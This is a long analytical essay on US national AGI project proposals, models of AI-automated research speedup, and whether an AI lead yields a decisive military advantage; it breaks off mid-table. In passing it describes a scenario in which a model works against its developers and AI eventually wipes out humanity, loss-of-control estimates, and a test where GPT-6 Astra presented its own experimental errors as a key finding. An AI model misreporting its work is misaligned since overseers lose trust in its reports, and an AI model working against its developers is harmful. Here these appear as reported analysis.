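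Like Aschenbrenner, the Harrises argue for starting early because security measures take a long time to put in place. A data center that could withstand a serious foreign intelligence service needs its defenses built in from the start, and teams studying whether existing buildings could reach that standard had provisionally concluded that they could not. Moving the supply of key parts out of China would take years. The Harrises also describe serious weaknesses: cheap sabotage could stop an expensive data center for months, replacement parts often come from China, and staff at leading labs told them that basic protections were missing. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about its own security seemed outdated. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, agreed with the Harrises that Chinese intelligence would outmatch the companies' defenses.

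The Harrises then attach conditions to any national project, and the order matters. The United States should secure its research before speeding it up, because otherwise each advance may help China as much as America. "Until we've secured the labs," they write, "there is no lead for us to lose." They also want:

- **Operations against rival projects.** They do not believe walls alone can protect a project, so American agencies would have to disrupt Chinese efforts from the first day. They accept that this could escalate.
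- **Several signatures on dangerous decisions.** Before a risky training run, separate leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI would each have to agree. At least one full-time expert on control would report directly to the head of the project.
- **Limits on the people in charge.** Someone has to set these up before they are needed, along with protection for whistleblowers and direct contact between overseers and technical staff. The Harrises take the chain of command for nuclear weapons as a partial model.
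- **The ability to stop.** Evidence of a security breach, of an AI that nobody can control or of failing oversight should be enough to halt development. They also want the country to keep the option of not building superintelligence at all.

This list is more demanding than the Commission's two instruments because of the Harrises' doubts about the project. They base their view of the control problem on talks with 12 current or former researchers at leading labs. Typical estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence ran from 10 to 80 percent, and specialists rarely went lower. A range that wide mostly shows that nobody knows the risk. But even a 10 percent chance would make the project a strange thing to race toward, and the Harrises acknowledge this. They would worry even if the project worked, because an official with a four-year appointment might end up with more power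 than any leader in history.

Their claims about the value of building superintelligence first need the same qualification. In the written study, they describe superintelligence as giving a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage to whoever builds and controls it. On the podcast, Edouard Harris said it was not clear that a country would get much advantage with today's methods, because a system so much smarter than its owners would act independently of them. The two claims are consistent only if the advantage depends on controlling the system as well as building it. Being first would then be very valuable to a country that has solved the control problem, but could leave a country that hasn't worse off.

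Jeremie Harris called the situation "overconstrained", and the speed of AI progress makes it so. The project needs secure buildings, domestic suppliers and tested oversight, which all take years, or at least many months, to put in place. So would the tamper-proof chips that might one day let the United States verify a deal with China. The insiders expected AI to take over most software engineering within a year. If they are right, the country probably cannot meet these conditions in time. If they are wrong by five or ten years, it can, but it has much less reason to hurry. The case for a well-run crash project is strongest between these two scenarios, where progress is fast enough to be an emergency but slow enough to leave time to meet the conditions.

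The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same findings. He thought the number of weaknesses to repair, the compromises with American values and the concentration of power were reason enough to avoid a project and try to rebuild trust with China. The Harrises replied that officials with experience of China currently see no possible deal, and that the technology to verify compliance does not yet exist. Both sides accepted that superintelligence might come soon, but they disagreed about whether to bet on controlling it or on reaching an understanding with China.

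*AI 2027*, the most detailed forecast of the period, did not recommend a government-led AGI project. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published this month-by-month scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at a fictional American company early in 2027 and roughly quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress. Automated researchers later multiply that pace about fiftyfold, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. The authors also published supporting forecasts, so readers can examine the basis for the speed they assume.

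*AI 2027* has two endings, and the government becomes deeply involved in both. After researchers find signs that their best model is working against them, a committee of officials and executives has to choose whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing China, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other they slow down, bring the country's leading AI efforts together, build a model they can trust and strike a deal with China, but a very small group ends up with enormous power. *AI 2027* presents both endings as prediction rather than advice. The scenario cannot prove that slowing down would work, since its writers chose the outcome. But it does separate two questions that the phrase "Manhattan Project" combines: whether the state should be in charge and whether it should hurry.

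### Preparing for speed without predicting it

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) explicitly take no position on whether AGI is close or how dangerous it would be. But their definition refers to systems that "may rapidly accelerate the development of even more advanced AI", and they thought meaningful self-improvement by AI systems "could happen in 2025", the following year. So they treat fast progress as a possibility that governments have to plan for.

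Their evidence comes from the history of technology. The people who built the first computers expected them to have very few uses. New inventions usually start out primitive and become important only after many improvements, or when someone combines them with another technology, as engineers combined lasers with glass fiber for communications. The authors conclude that governments should expect surprises. If AI transforms the world in the same way, through many improvements and combinations, there may be no single moment at which one country has won the race.

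Their proposals are accordingly defensive. They want governments to be able to judge for themselves what the worst people and states could do with the best models, and whether a highly capable model could escape control. Companies, they write, "should not grade their own homework." They also want governments to develop countermeasures, which may mean working with dangerous AI under strict safeguards, much as vaccine researchers handle dangerous pathogens. Finally, they want governments to have a "playbook of options" ready as self-improving AI approaches, so that governments can decide when to take extraordinary measures to secure the most advanced models.

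This would be expensive and would bring the state much closer to the companies. The Hoover Institution's summary of *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* describes a "historic public-private partnership" with at least ten major issues to settle, including electricity, land permits, scarce hardware and the defense of data centers. A national AGI project would need much of this too, but the partnership's purpose is to protect a group of allied countries from hostile uses of AI, and it would be useful even if AGI never came.

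Zelikow and colleagues want this to be an allied effort from the beginning, which also sets them apart from the USCC and the Harrises. They picture a small circle of countries cooperating on defense, a larger one of AI producers and suppliers, and a still wider community concerned about the risks. Their argument is practical, since the talent, chips and money behind advanced AI come from many countries. A slow intelligence explosion would suit this plan better than a fast one, because building a coalition takes time, even if independent testing can begin with today's models.

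Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND Corporation take a similar approach in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). They consider AGI plausible but its arrival uncertain, and ask how it could affect national security. AGI might suddenly give one country a "wonder weapon", or shift the balance of power more gradually through the economy and the armed forces. It might also help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction, or act as an agent that people cannot control. The pursuit of AGI might cause a crisis between states even if the technology fell short of expectations.

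The list is useful because it shows that a remedy for one problem can make another worse. A crash program is a natural response to the wonder weapon problem, but it does little about amateurs with pathogens, may shorten the time for work on control, and could frighten a rival into acting first. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is imminent and will be decisive can put the wonder weapon above the other problems. Mitre and Predd are not sure, so they look for policies that would work in several possible futures, and betting on winning a race is not obviously one of them.

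The Hoover and RAND papers are not wholly independent of each other or of the rest of this literature. Jason Matheny, who co-wrote the Hoover paper, was then head of RAND, and his co-author Eric Schmidt later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Still, the papers show that one can take very fast progress seriously, even as a possibility for the following year, and conclude that the government's first job is to find out what AI systems can do.

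| Document | Expected speed | Main evidence | Request to the state | Does the request depend on speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USCC, November 2024 | No forecast | Chinese ambitions and the benefits of moving first | Fund a race to AGI through company contracts and priority supplies | No. It depends on rivalry with China and the fear of surprise |
| Zelikow and colleagues, December 2024 | No position, but self-improving AI possible in 2025 | Past technological surprises and recent AI progress | Test dangerous models, develop countermeasures and organize allied defense | Mostly no. Only the emergency measures assume rapid change |
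| Mitre and Predd, February 2025 | Uncertain | Analysis of several possible outcomes | Prepare for five different problems at once | No |
| Harris and Harris, April 2025 | Possibly very fast, with no guarantee | Lab insiders, scaling trends and Aschenbrenner | Secure labs and data centers now, and put strict conditions on any national project | Partly. Spying is a problem at any speed, but the rush to build is not |
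| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superintelligence around the end of 2027 | The authors' own forecasts | None, since the authors present it as a prediction | Not applicable |

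## Checking the claim that AI will compress AI research

Aschenbrenner claims that automated researchers could do ten years' worth of work on algorithms in a year or less. This assumes that progress speeds up sharply when AI takes over a lab's research, and that the faster pace lasts long enough to produce a decade's worth of progress. The evidence on the initial speedup has improved considerably since 2024, mostly in the autumn of 2026, but whether the speedup would last is still mainly a theoretical question.

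### The arithmetic

At half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, algorithmic progress adds up to 5 OOM in a decade. Fitting that into one year would require progress to be ten times as fast. Aschenbrenner estimated that computing power was adding another half an OOM a year, but automated researchers would speed up algorithmic progress first, because new chip factories take years to build.

The tenfold figure comes from the size of the workforce. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, Aschenbrenner thinks a few more years of growth in computing capacity would let the labs run as many as 100 million human-equivalent automated researchers, and he expects them to work faster than people before long. If a lab has a few hundred people working on algorithms, 100 million is several hundred thousand times as many, and with the extra speed, research effort would rise more than a millionfold.

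Aschenbrenner needs only a tenfold gain in pace from all this. Suppose that pace varies as effort to the power k. Then

(10⁶)ᵏ = 10, so k = 1/6.

With that exponent, a lab that doubles its research effort makes progress only 12 percent faster, and it needs 2⁶ = 64 times the effort to make progress twice as fast. The objection that a million researchers would duplicate each other's work and queue for the same chips therefore doesn't refute him, because he has already allowed for most of their effort being wasted. Even with k = 1/10, a millionfold rise in effort would make progress about four times as fast.

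Nobody has seen research effort rise a millionfold in any field, so the power law might hold when a lab doubles its staff a few times but fail at that scale. If research needs some input that stays fixed, extra effort eventually adds almost nothing, and no single exponent fits. The calculation therefore can't show that the tenfold figure is right, although it makes the figure look modest.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

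Economists have a standard model of research that separates the jump from what follows it. Let A be the level of software, measured by how much a lab can do with a given chip, and let E be research effort. Software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × E^k.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, E^k / A^b, where k has the same role as before and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort stays constant, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^b. Labs have so far kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more chips.

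If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers. E then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(k−b). Growth accelerates only if k is larger than b, which means the ratio r = k/b is above 1.

If b = 0.5 and k = 0.6, then r = 1.2, and every tenfold improvement in software makes growth 26 percent faster (10^0.1 = 1.26). With the same b but k = 0.4, r = 0.8, and each tenfold improvement makes growth 21 percent slower. The table shows the time needed to gain 5 OOM in each case, starting from 0.5 OOM a year, with different jumps in pace when AI takes over. The middle column has k = 0.5.

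| Jump in pace | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 years | 10 years | 5.9 years |
| Twofold | 9.4 years | 5 years | 3.0 years |
| Tenfold | 1.9 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |

Most of the theoretical argument has been about r, because with r above 1 the equation has software improving without limit in a finite time, though real software would reach limits first. But the initial jump matters more to the claim that ten years of progress will fit into one. With r at 1.2 and no jump, the decade's progress takes almost six years, while with r at 0.8 and a tenfold jump it takes less than two. Proving that r is below 1 would therefore show that the explosion eventually dies down, but not that it will be slow.

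Aschenbrenner's cautiously low value of k makes the jump he predicts more believable, but it also makes continued acceleration less likely. If k is 1/6, r exceeds 1 only if b is below 1/6, meaning that ideas get harder to find very slowly. His argument doesn't depend on continued acceleration, though, since he needs the higher pace for only about a year.

The best-known attempt to estimate r is Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. They conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Their central estimate of r is about 1.2, which is above 1, but their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both an explosion and feedback that dies out fairly quickly, so the data don't settle which would happen.

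A follow-up from Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, uses such estimates to guess that software improvements alone have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. Both guesses assume that AI has already automated AI research, so they don't account for the chance that it never does.

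Forethought measures its ten years in total progress, from both chips and software, while Aschenbrenner's essay refers to ten years of algorithmic progress alone. By his figures, chips and algorithms together add about 1 order of magnitude (OOM) a year, so his decade of algorithmic progress, which is 5 OOM, equals five years of total progress. Forethought's odds on his claim would therefore fall between 20 and 60 percent. That is likely enough for a government to reasonably prepare for it, but the claim is far from established.

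Errors in the 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues would also weaken both Forethought papers, since both draw heavily on them. One critic, replying to *How quick and big* online, worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence that the numbers are well grounded. That worry is fair and applies to the whole literature, including the table above. The equation helps show which assumptions matter, but most of the values people put into it are educated guesses.

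### Four objections

**Experiments need chips.** Most ideas for improving AI have to be tested, and each test takes computing time. If a million new researchers had to share the chips that a few hundred people use now, they would spend most of their time waiting for them. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them as research advances. This helps only if the experiments a lab needs don't grow just as fast. A trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it at full size takes a good share of the lab's hardware.

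Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where labor means how fast each researcher works. If a lab's computing power stays fixed, its researchers must work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research, and about 66 times as fast to increase it tenfold. Automated researchers might work that fast. But if the rule is even roughly right, making a lab's staff ten times as productive would speed up its research by much less than ten times.

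**Some tasks may resist automation.** Suppose AI does 90 percent of a lab's work instantly, but the other 10 percent still takes people as long as before. The lab then works ten times faster, and improving the automated part can't speed it up further. If AI does only half the work, the lab can work at most twice as fast. People who expect rapid progress reply that the remaining tasks won't keep taking as long, because people will move onto them and the next model will automate some of them. That is plausible for many tasks, but the reply fails if the last tasks to be automated are also the ones everything else depends on, such as choosing what to test and noticing when a result is wrong.

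**Ideas get harder to find.** The model already includes this objection as b. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that when a lab speeds up, it also uses up its easy ideas faster, and then needs ever more help from AI to hold the new pace. A single jump in productivity therefore gives a burst of progress that fades unless the AI researchers keep improving or multiplying. Those who expect AI to compress research reply that the AI researchers would do both, which is the claim that r is high enough.

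The AI engineer James Bradbury raised a less theoretical objection. Universities already employ thousands of machine-learning researchers, many times more than any one lab, yet these academics add little to progress at the frontier. Why should millions of automated researchers do better? Possible reasons are that academics write papers for other academics, don't know the labs' unpublished methods, and can't test ideas on the largest models, whereas automated researchers would work on whatever the lab chose and have all of its code.

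The automated researchers would have no more chips than the lab does, though. If academics lag mainly because they are working on the wrong things, Bradbury's question poses little problem for Aschenbrenner. But if they lag mainly because they lack hardware, most of the automated researchers could end up in the same position, with plenty of ideas and too few chips to test them. Cotra suggests a partial solution, which is to use AI to let an existing researcher do ten days' work in one day. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, since large groups spend much of their time coordinating.

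### What trials, surveys and code counts found

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with open-source software developers, allowing AI on some of each developer's tasks and forbidding it on others. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. Randomizing is the best way to show cause and effect, because only chance decides which tasks get AI. The trial measured the effect of early-2025 tools on those developers and their projects, and those tools are now badly out of date. METR has found the trial hard to repeat because developers no longer want to work without AI, which is some evidence that the effect has changed.

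The trial's more lasting finding is that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all, which is a reason to be careful with surveys. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median estimates of how much AI had changed the value of people's work were between 1.4 and 2 times, and the median estimate for speed was three times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any subgroup, perhaps because they remembered the trial. Respondents put the gain in value at 2 times for March 2026 and, looking back, at 1.3 times for March 2025, so the upward trend depends partly on memory.

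Surveys inside the labs have the same weakness, and their respondents also have reasons to be enthusiastic. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it judged that a survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, and METR also objected to the framing and coarseness of the questions.

Counting code avoids self-assessment. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa worked out what that might mean for research. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

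8^0.5 = 2.83,

so each researcher gets almost three times as much done. By Greenblatt's rule, that would make overall progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Kwa found that the answer hardly changes if one makes coding easier or harder to substitute for other work. It depends much more on what the code is. In METR's trial, developers wrote more lines when they could use AI, with a very rough central estimate of 1.83 times as many. Correcting for that, and for AI helping more with unimportant code, lowers the gain per researcher to about 2. Code counts also include code that nobody would have written by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a web page for watching long-running AI jobs, which is nice to have but doesn't advance research much. Code counts can show that the work has changed enormously, but estimating research progress from them requires a model and some guesses, and Kwa notes that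 others at METR disagree with his.

Anthropic's own assessment in April was lower. The company said that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress, and that the gains were more in engineering work than in research judgment. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a lab whose researchers are 2.8 times as productive could still progress less than twice as fast overall.

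### Inside Anthropic

The most important measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate.

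The figure rests on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

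A trend like this can show that progress has sped up, but not why. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI's own help accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025. One such factor could be better methods that people found without AI's help. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, three of four measures showed progress speeding up from 2023 onward, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, within METR's baseline period, so these models don't easily explain a further change after October 2025, but a similar improvement in methods could.

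Outsiders can't check METR's reasons for the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. The publicly available models tell a weaker story. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, who finds the acceleration obvious, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one sudden step and otherwise no change of pace. It takes Anthropic's unreleased models to rule that out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.)

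Still, METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it used the company's models for free, and its people had not expected a large effect. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The best current estimate for this one company is a twofold pace, with wide error bars. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's models may plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

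Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argues that for AI to double the pace of progress, it would have to increase researchers' labor by much more than twofold. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to arrive perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If labor and experiment compute matter equally in finding algorithms, labor has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She estimates about 10 times after allowing for the easy ideas already used up. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about 12 times.

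The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because self-reports have been wrong before and Cotra chose round numbers for the other steps. But if the staff are right, Aschenbrenner's exponent of 1/6 was too low. If 12 times the labor makes algorithms arrive 2 to 3 times as fast, k is roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Some of the difference must come from faster researchers being more useful than additional ones.

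### From a twofold pace to a forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's publication. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. That is close to what one gets by crediting AI with 80 percent of the measured increase:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

They say this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down much. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

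They used several methods to forecast when the automated researcher would arrive. Extending recent progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and extending the staff's reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. A more elaborate model, restricted to scenarios with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026, gave February 2027, but gave a later date when they also assumed a speedup of only 1.2 in May. Nearly all of these methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so they don't independently confirm one another, and most of the forecasts would be wrong if the 1.7 figure were wrong.

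The group's forecasting record is mixed, but the group is unusually open about it. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found measurable progress running at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had hardly changed. Less than three months later, the group had to explain a speedup that had less than a 4 percent chance under even its most aggressive model. To their credit, they acknowledge this. But their forecast moved this far because of one partly redacted assessment, so the next assessment could move it back.

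### Tests of real work

Benchmarks mostly use tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks. Epoch AI tried to create a more realistic test by giving models the work its own staff do, from planning research projects to designing graphics, and grading the results as it would grade a person's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the two best models each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They count that as failure because a human employee would have to revise the same work.

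Some of the mistakes matter a great deal for automated research, because a lab with a million AI researchers that made them would quickly produce many wrong results. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the models it was testing to too little text, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. The models Epoch tested did better at coding and data analysis, and Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in a single attempt.

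In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index, but Astra scored 17 points lower on the real work. METR's estimate uses Anthropic's version of the same index. If two models with equal scores can differ this much in practice, improving twice as fast on the index need not mean improving twice as fast at research.

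These tests show whether a model can do a job alone, not how much it helps a person who checks its work, so a model that fails them could still speed up research a lot. By the earlier calculation, a lab can double its pace if AI does half of the work, and coding may well be half. Cotra's tenfold figure for labor is harder to reconcile with Epoch's results, because AI would have to be doing at least 90 percent of researchers' work, though Anthropic has stronger models than the ones Epoch could test. METR expects the measurement problem to get worse, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

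### How Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up

The rate of algorithmic progress that Aschenbrenner started from was a little higher than Epoch's estimate, but close enough for his argument. He was right that chatbots would turn into agents that do long tasks. In mid-2026, Kwa wrote that very little code was still written by hand.

His headline forecast, that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", is harder to grade because he didn't give a probability. If AGI means a system that can do a remote worker's whole job, Epoch's tests are strong evidence that no public model could do this by November 2026. The forecast still has a year to run, and the AI Futures Project now puts the odds of something at least as demanding at around even. The date, which many readers thought absurd in 2024, no longer looks that way, though the people giving those odds have long expected fast progress.

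The claim that matters most for the government project, that AI will compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, is still untested. It describes what happens after AI has taken over the research, and people still direct the research at Anthropic. A twofold pace with partial automation could be an early stage of a tenfold one, or it could be most of what AI can add before experiments and judgment become the limit. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

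### Questions to ask of any compression claim

- **What speeds up?** Kwa's figures for a single company in a single quarter are eight times the code, 2.8 times the output per researcher and 1.8 times the overall progress. A writer can pick any of them and call it the speedup. Faster progress in other sciences or in weapons is a further claim that needs its own evidence.
- **From what baseline?** METR compared Anthropic with its own recent past, which was already fast. Totals can mislead too. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, largely because Anthropic, which grows about tenfold a year, had become a bigger part of the total. A sum can accelerate when none of its parts does.
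- **For how long?** A twofold pace that lasts a year yields one extra year of progress. To gain a decade's progress at that pace takes five years.
- **With what hardware?** Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule raises research input about 1.6-fold a year without any help from AI researchers. Forethought's odds leave that growth out, so they understate total progress if the chips keep coming. A forecast that includes it may be right about the pace and still give AI researchers too much of the credit.

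## Checking whether faster research gives a decisive military lead

Even if AI makes AI research ten times as fast, getting a decisive military lead from better training algorithms would take two more steps. AI would have to speed up the science and engineering behind weapons, and the armed forces would then have to turn the new technology into working equipment and learn to use it. Aschenbrenner often treats these steps as one, but they face different obstacles.

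### From AI research to other sciences

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The argument starts from the amount of research labor in the world. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the AI equivalent could grow about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets ten times cheaper in computing power each year, while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5 times:

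10 × 2.5 = 25.

While AI does only a small share of research, this growth hardly changes the total. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total rises quickly. It is 26 times what people supply alone after one year, and 626 times after two. Suppose, as in the earlier arithmetic on AI research, that the pace of progress varies as effort to the power k, and set k at a cautious 1/4. The pace is then 2.3 times the human one after one year, 5 times after two and 11 times after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of the underlying trends to slow by about half over the decade as power and other resources run short, but even if growth were only 12.5-fold a year, the pace would reach ten times the human one less than a year later.

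This calculation counts only thinking, and experiments can slow other sciences just as they can slow AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the speedup would be uneven, and expect it to be greatest in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. Most weapons seem closer to the slow group because they need physical tests, such as flying a missile or trying a submarine detector in the ocean, while hacking tools belong in the fast group.

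For illustration, say a new weapon takes 12 years, with six for research and design, three for testing and three for building the production line. If AI makes research and design ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the weapon takes

0.6 + 3 + 3 = 6.6 years,

which is not quite twice as fast as before.

Aschenbrenner answers that AI would speed up the physical work too. In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of Situational Awareness, he argues that robotics is now mainly a problem of algorithms, which automated researchers could solve. Robots working at ten times human speed would then run the laboratories and factories. He allows for "a few years of delay" while engineers test the robots in the physical world and build the first large batches. That is sensible, but it fits badly with his claim that a lead of months could be decisive. If the robots take three years, a rival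 three months behind will have matched the AI that designed them long before the robots are ready.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of change will depend more on people and organizations than on AI's abilities. For example, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years however quickly AI found the molecule. They criticize AI executives who predict a compressed century for often ignoring such obstacles. They don't treat the obstacles as permanent, and ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could speed up drug testing.

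Their essay announces a research organization and sets out its outlook, so it doesn't estimate how long the delays would be. It also partly agrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think institutions would struggle to keep up. They illustrate this by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. People land on the moon in 1929, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that leaders would make worse decisions, while Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the technology would take longer to have its effects, and both could happen.

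Aschenbrenner expects regulation and public resistance to slow the civilian economy, but thinks competition might force governments to remove the barriers to military production. That is plausible, since governments at war have often waived their own rules. Waiving them would eliminate the paperwork, but test flights and factory construction would still take time.

### What the Gulf War comparison can support

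In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner bases his comparison with the 1991 Gulf War on the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and roughly as many troops and tanks as the coalition. It had also had time to dig in, and attacking a dug-in army normally takes three to five times as many soldiers. The war killed 292 people on the coalition side and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner points out that the coalition's technology was nothing magical. It included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

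The comparison is good evidence that a country doesn't need science-fiction weapons to crush a large conventional army. Whether a lead in AI would produce a gap of that size is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose two countries follow the same path of progress, one of them L months behind the other, and that research runs at ten times the old speed once AI takes over. The leader is then at most 10L months of old-style progress ahead:

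3 months × 10 = 30 months, or 2.5 years

24 months × 10 = 240 months, or 20 years.

These are upper limits because the gap takes time to open. On the day the leader's research speeds up, it is still only L months ahead. After t more months it has made 10t months of progress, while the follower, still at the old speed, has made t. The gap is therefore L + 9t, and it reaches 10L only when t equals L and the follower speeds up too. If the leader has a 24-month lead but its fast period lasts only a year, the gap peaks at

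24 + 9 × 12 = 132 months, or 11 years.

So Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's is strongest at the upper end of that range, and it holds only if the tenfold pace lasts for years and applies to weapons as well as software. At that pace, a three-month lead is worth at most two and a half years of progress at the old rate, and many armies use equipment that differs in age by more than that. For three months to be worth 20 years, research would have to be 80 times as fast as before.

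Aschenbrenner makes a different argument for the three-month case. He says that during a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate human-level AI from AI well beyond it. The leader might then win with superhuman hacking, small drone swarms that threaten enemy officials and their families, or tailored biological weapons. That may be possible, but the Gulf War is not evidence for it. Such a win would depend on finding a few weapons that work almost immediately against an opponent who has never seen them.

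Faster research also doesn't lengthen the lead. The follower still reaches each point on the path L months after the leader, whatever the speed of research. If the leader has a three-month lead and invents a weapon on March 1, the follower invents it on June 1. Iraq, by contrast, could not have acquired the coalition's equipment by waiting until the summer of 1991. A country with a short lead therefore has to use its advantage before the rival has the same technology, or make the advantage last. It might sabotage the rival's data centers, force the rival into an agreement it can't escape, or build factories so quickly that the rival never catches up.

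Two countries won't follow exactly the same path. A leader with more chips could pull further ahead in calendar time as well, and a follower could save time by learning from the leader's results. But anyone who claims that a short lead will become permanent has to explain why the follower couldn't catch up.

### Building and using the weapons

Suppose a new weapon takes 24 months to go from finished design to working units, and the leading country finishes its design three months before its rival. Both countries face the same delay, so the leader still deploys the weapon three months earlier. But by then the rival has had the same design for 21 months and could have used that time to work on a defense. If the weapon were software that was ready to use at once, the rival would not have had that warning.

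Armies also replace their equipment gradually. If steady production takes five years to re-equip a whole force, a country with a three-month lead has re-equipped 5 percent of its force when its rival begins, or 40 percent with a 24-month lead. Meanwhile, ten-times-faster research keeps making new designs obsolete, so the leader has to choose between mass-producing equipment that will soon be out of date and waiting for something better.

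Situational Awareness argues that an industrial explosion, in which robot factories build more robot factories, would solve the problem of production. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could reach 30 percent a year or more, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". The table shows the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's if the two economies were otherwise equal and followed the same path.

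| Growth rate | 3-month lead | 24-month lead |
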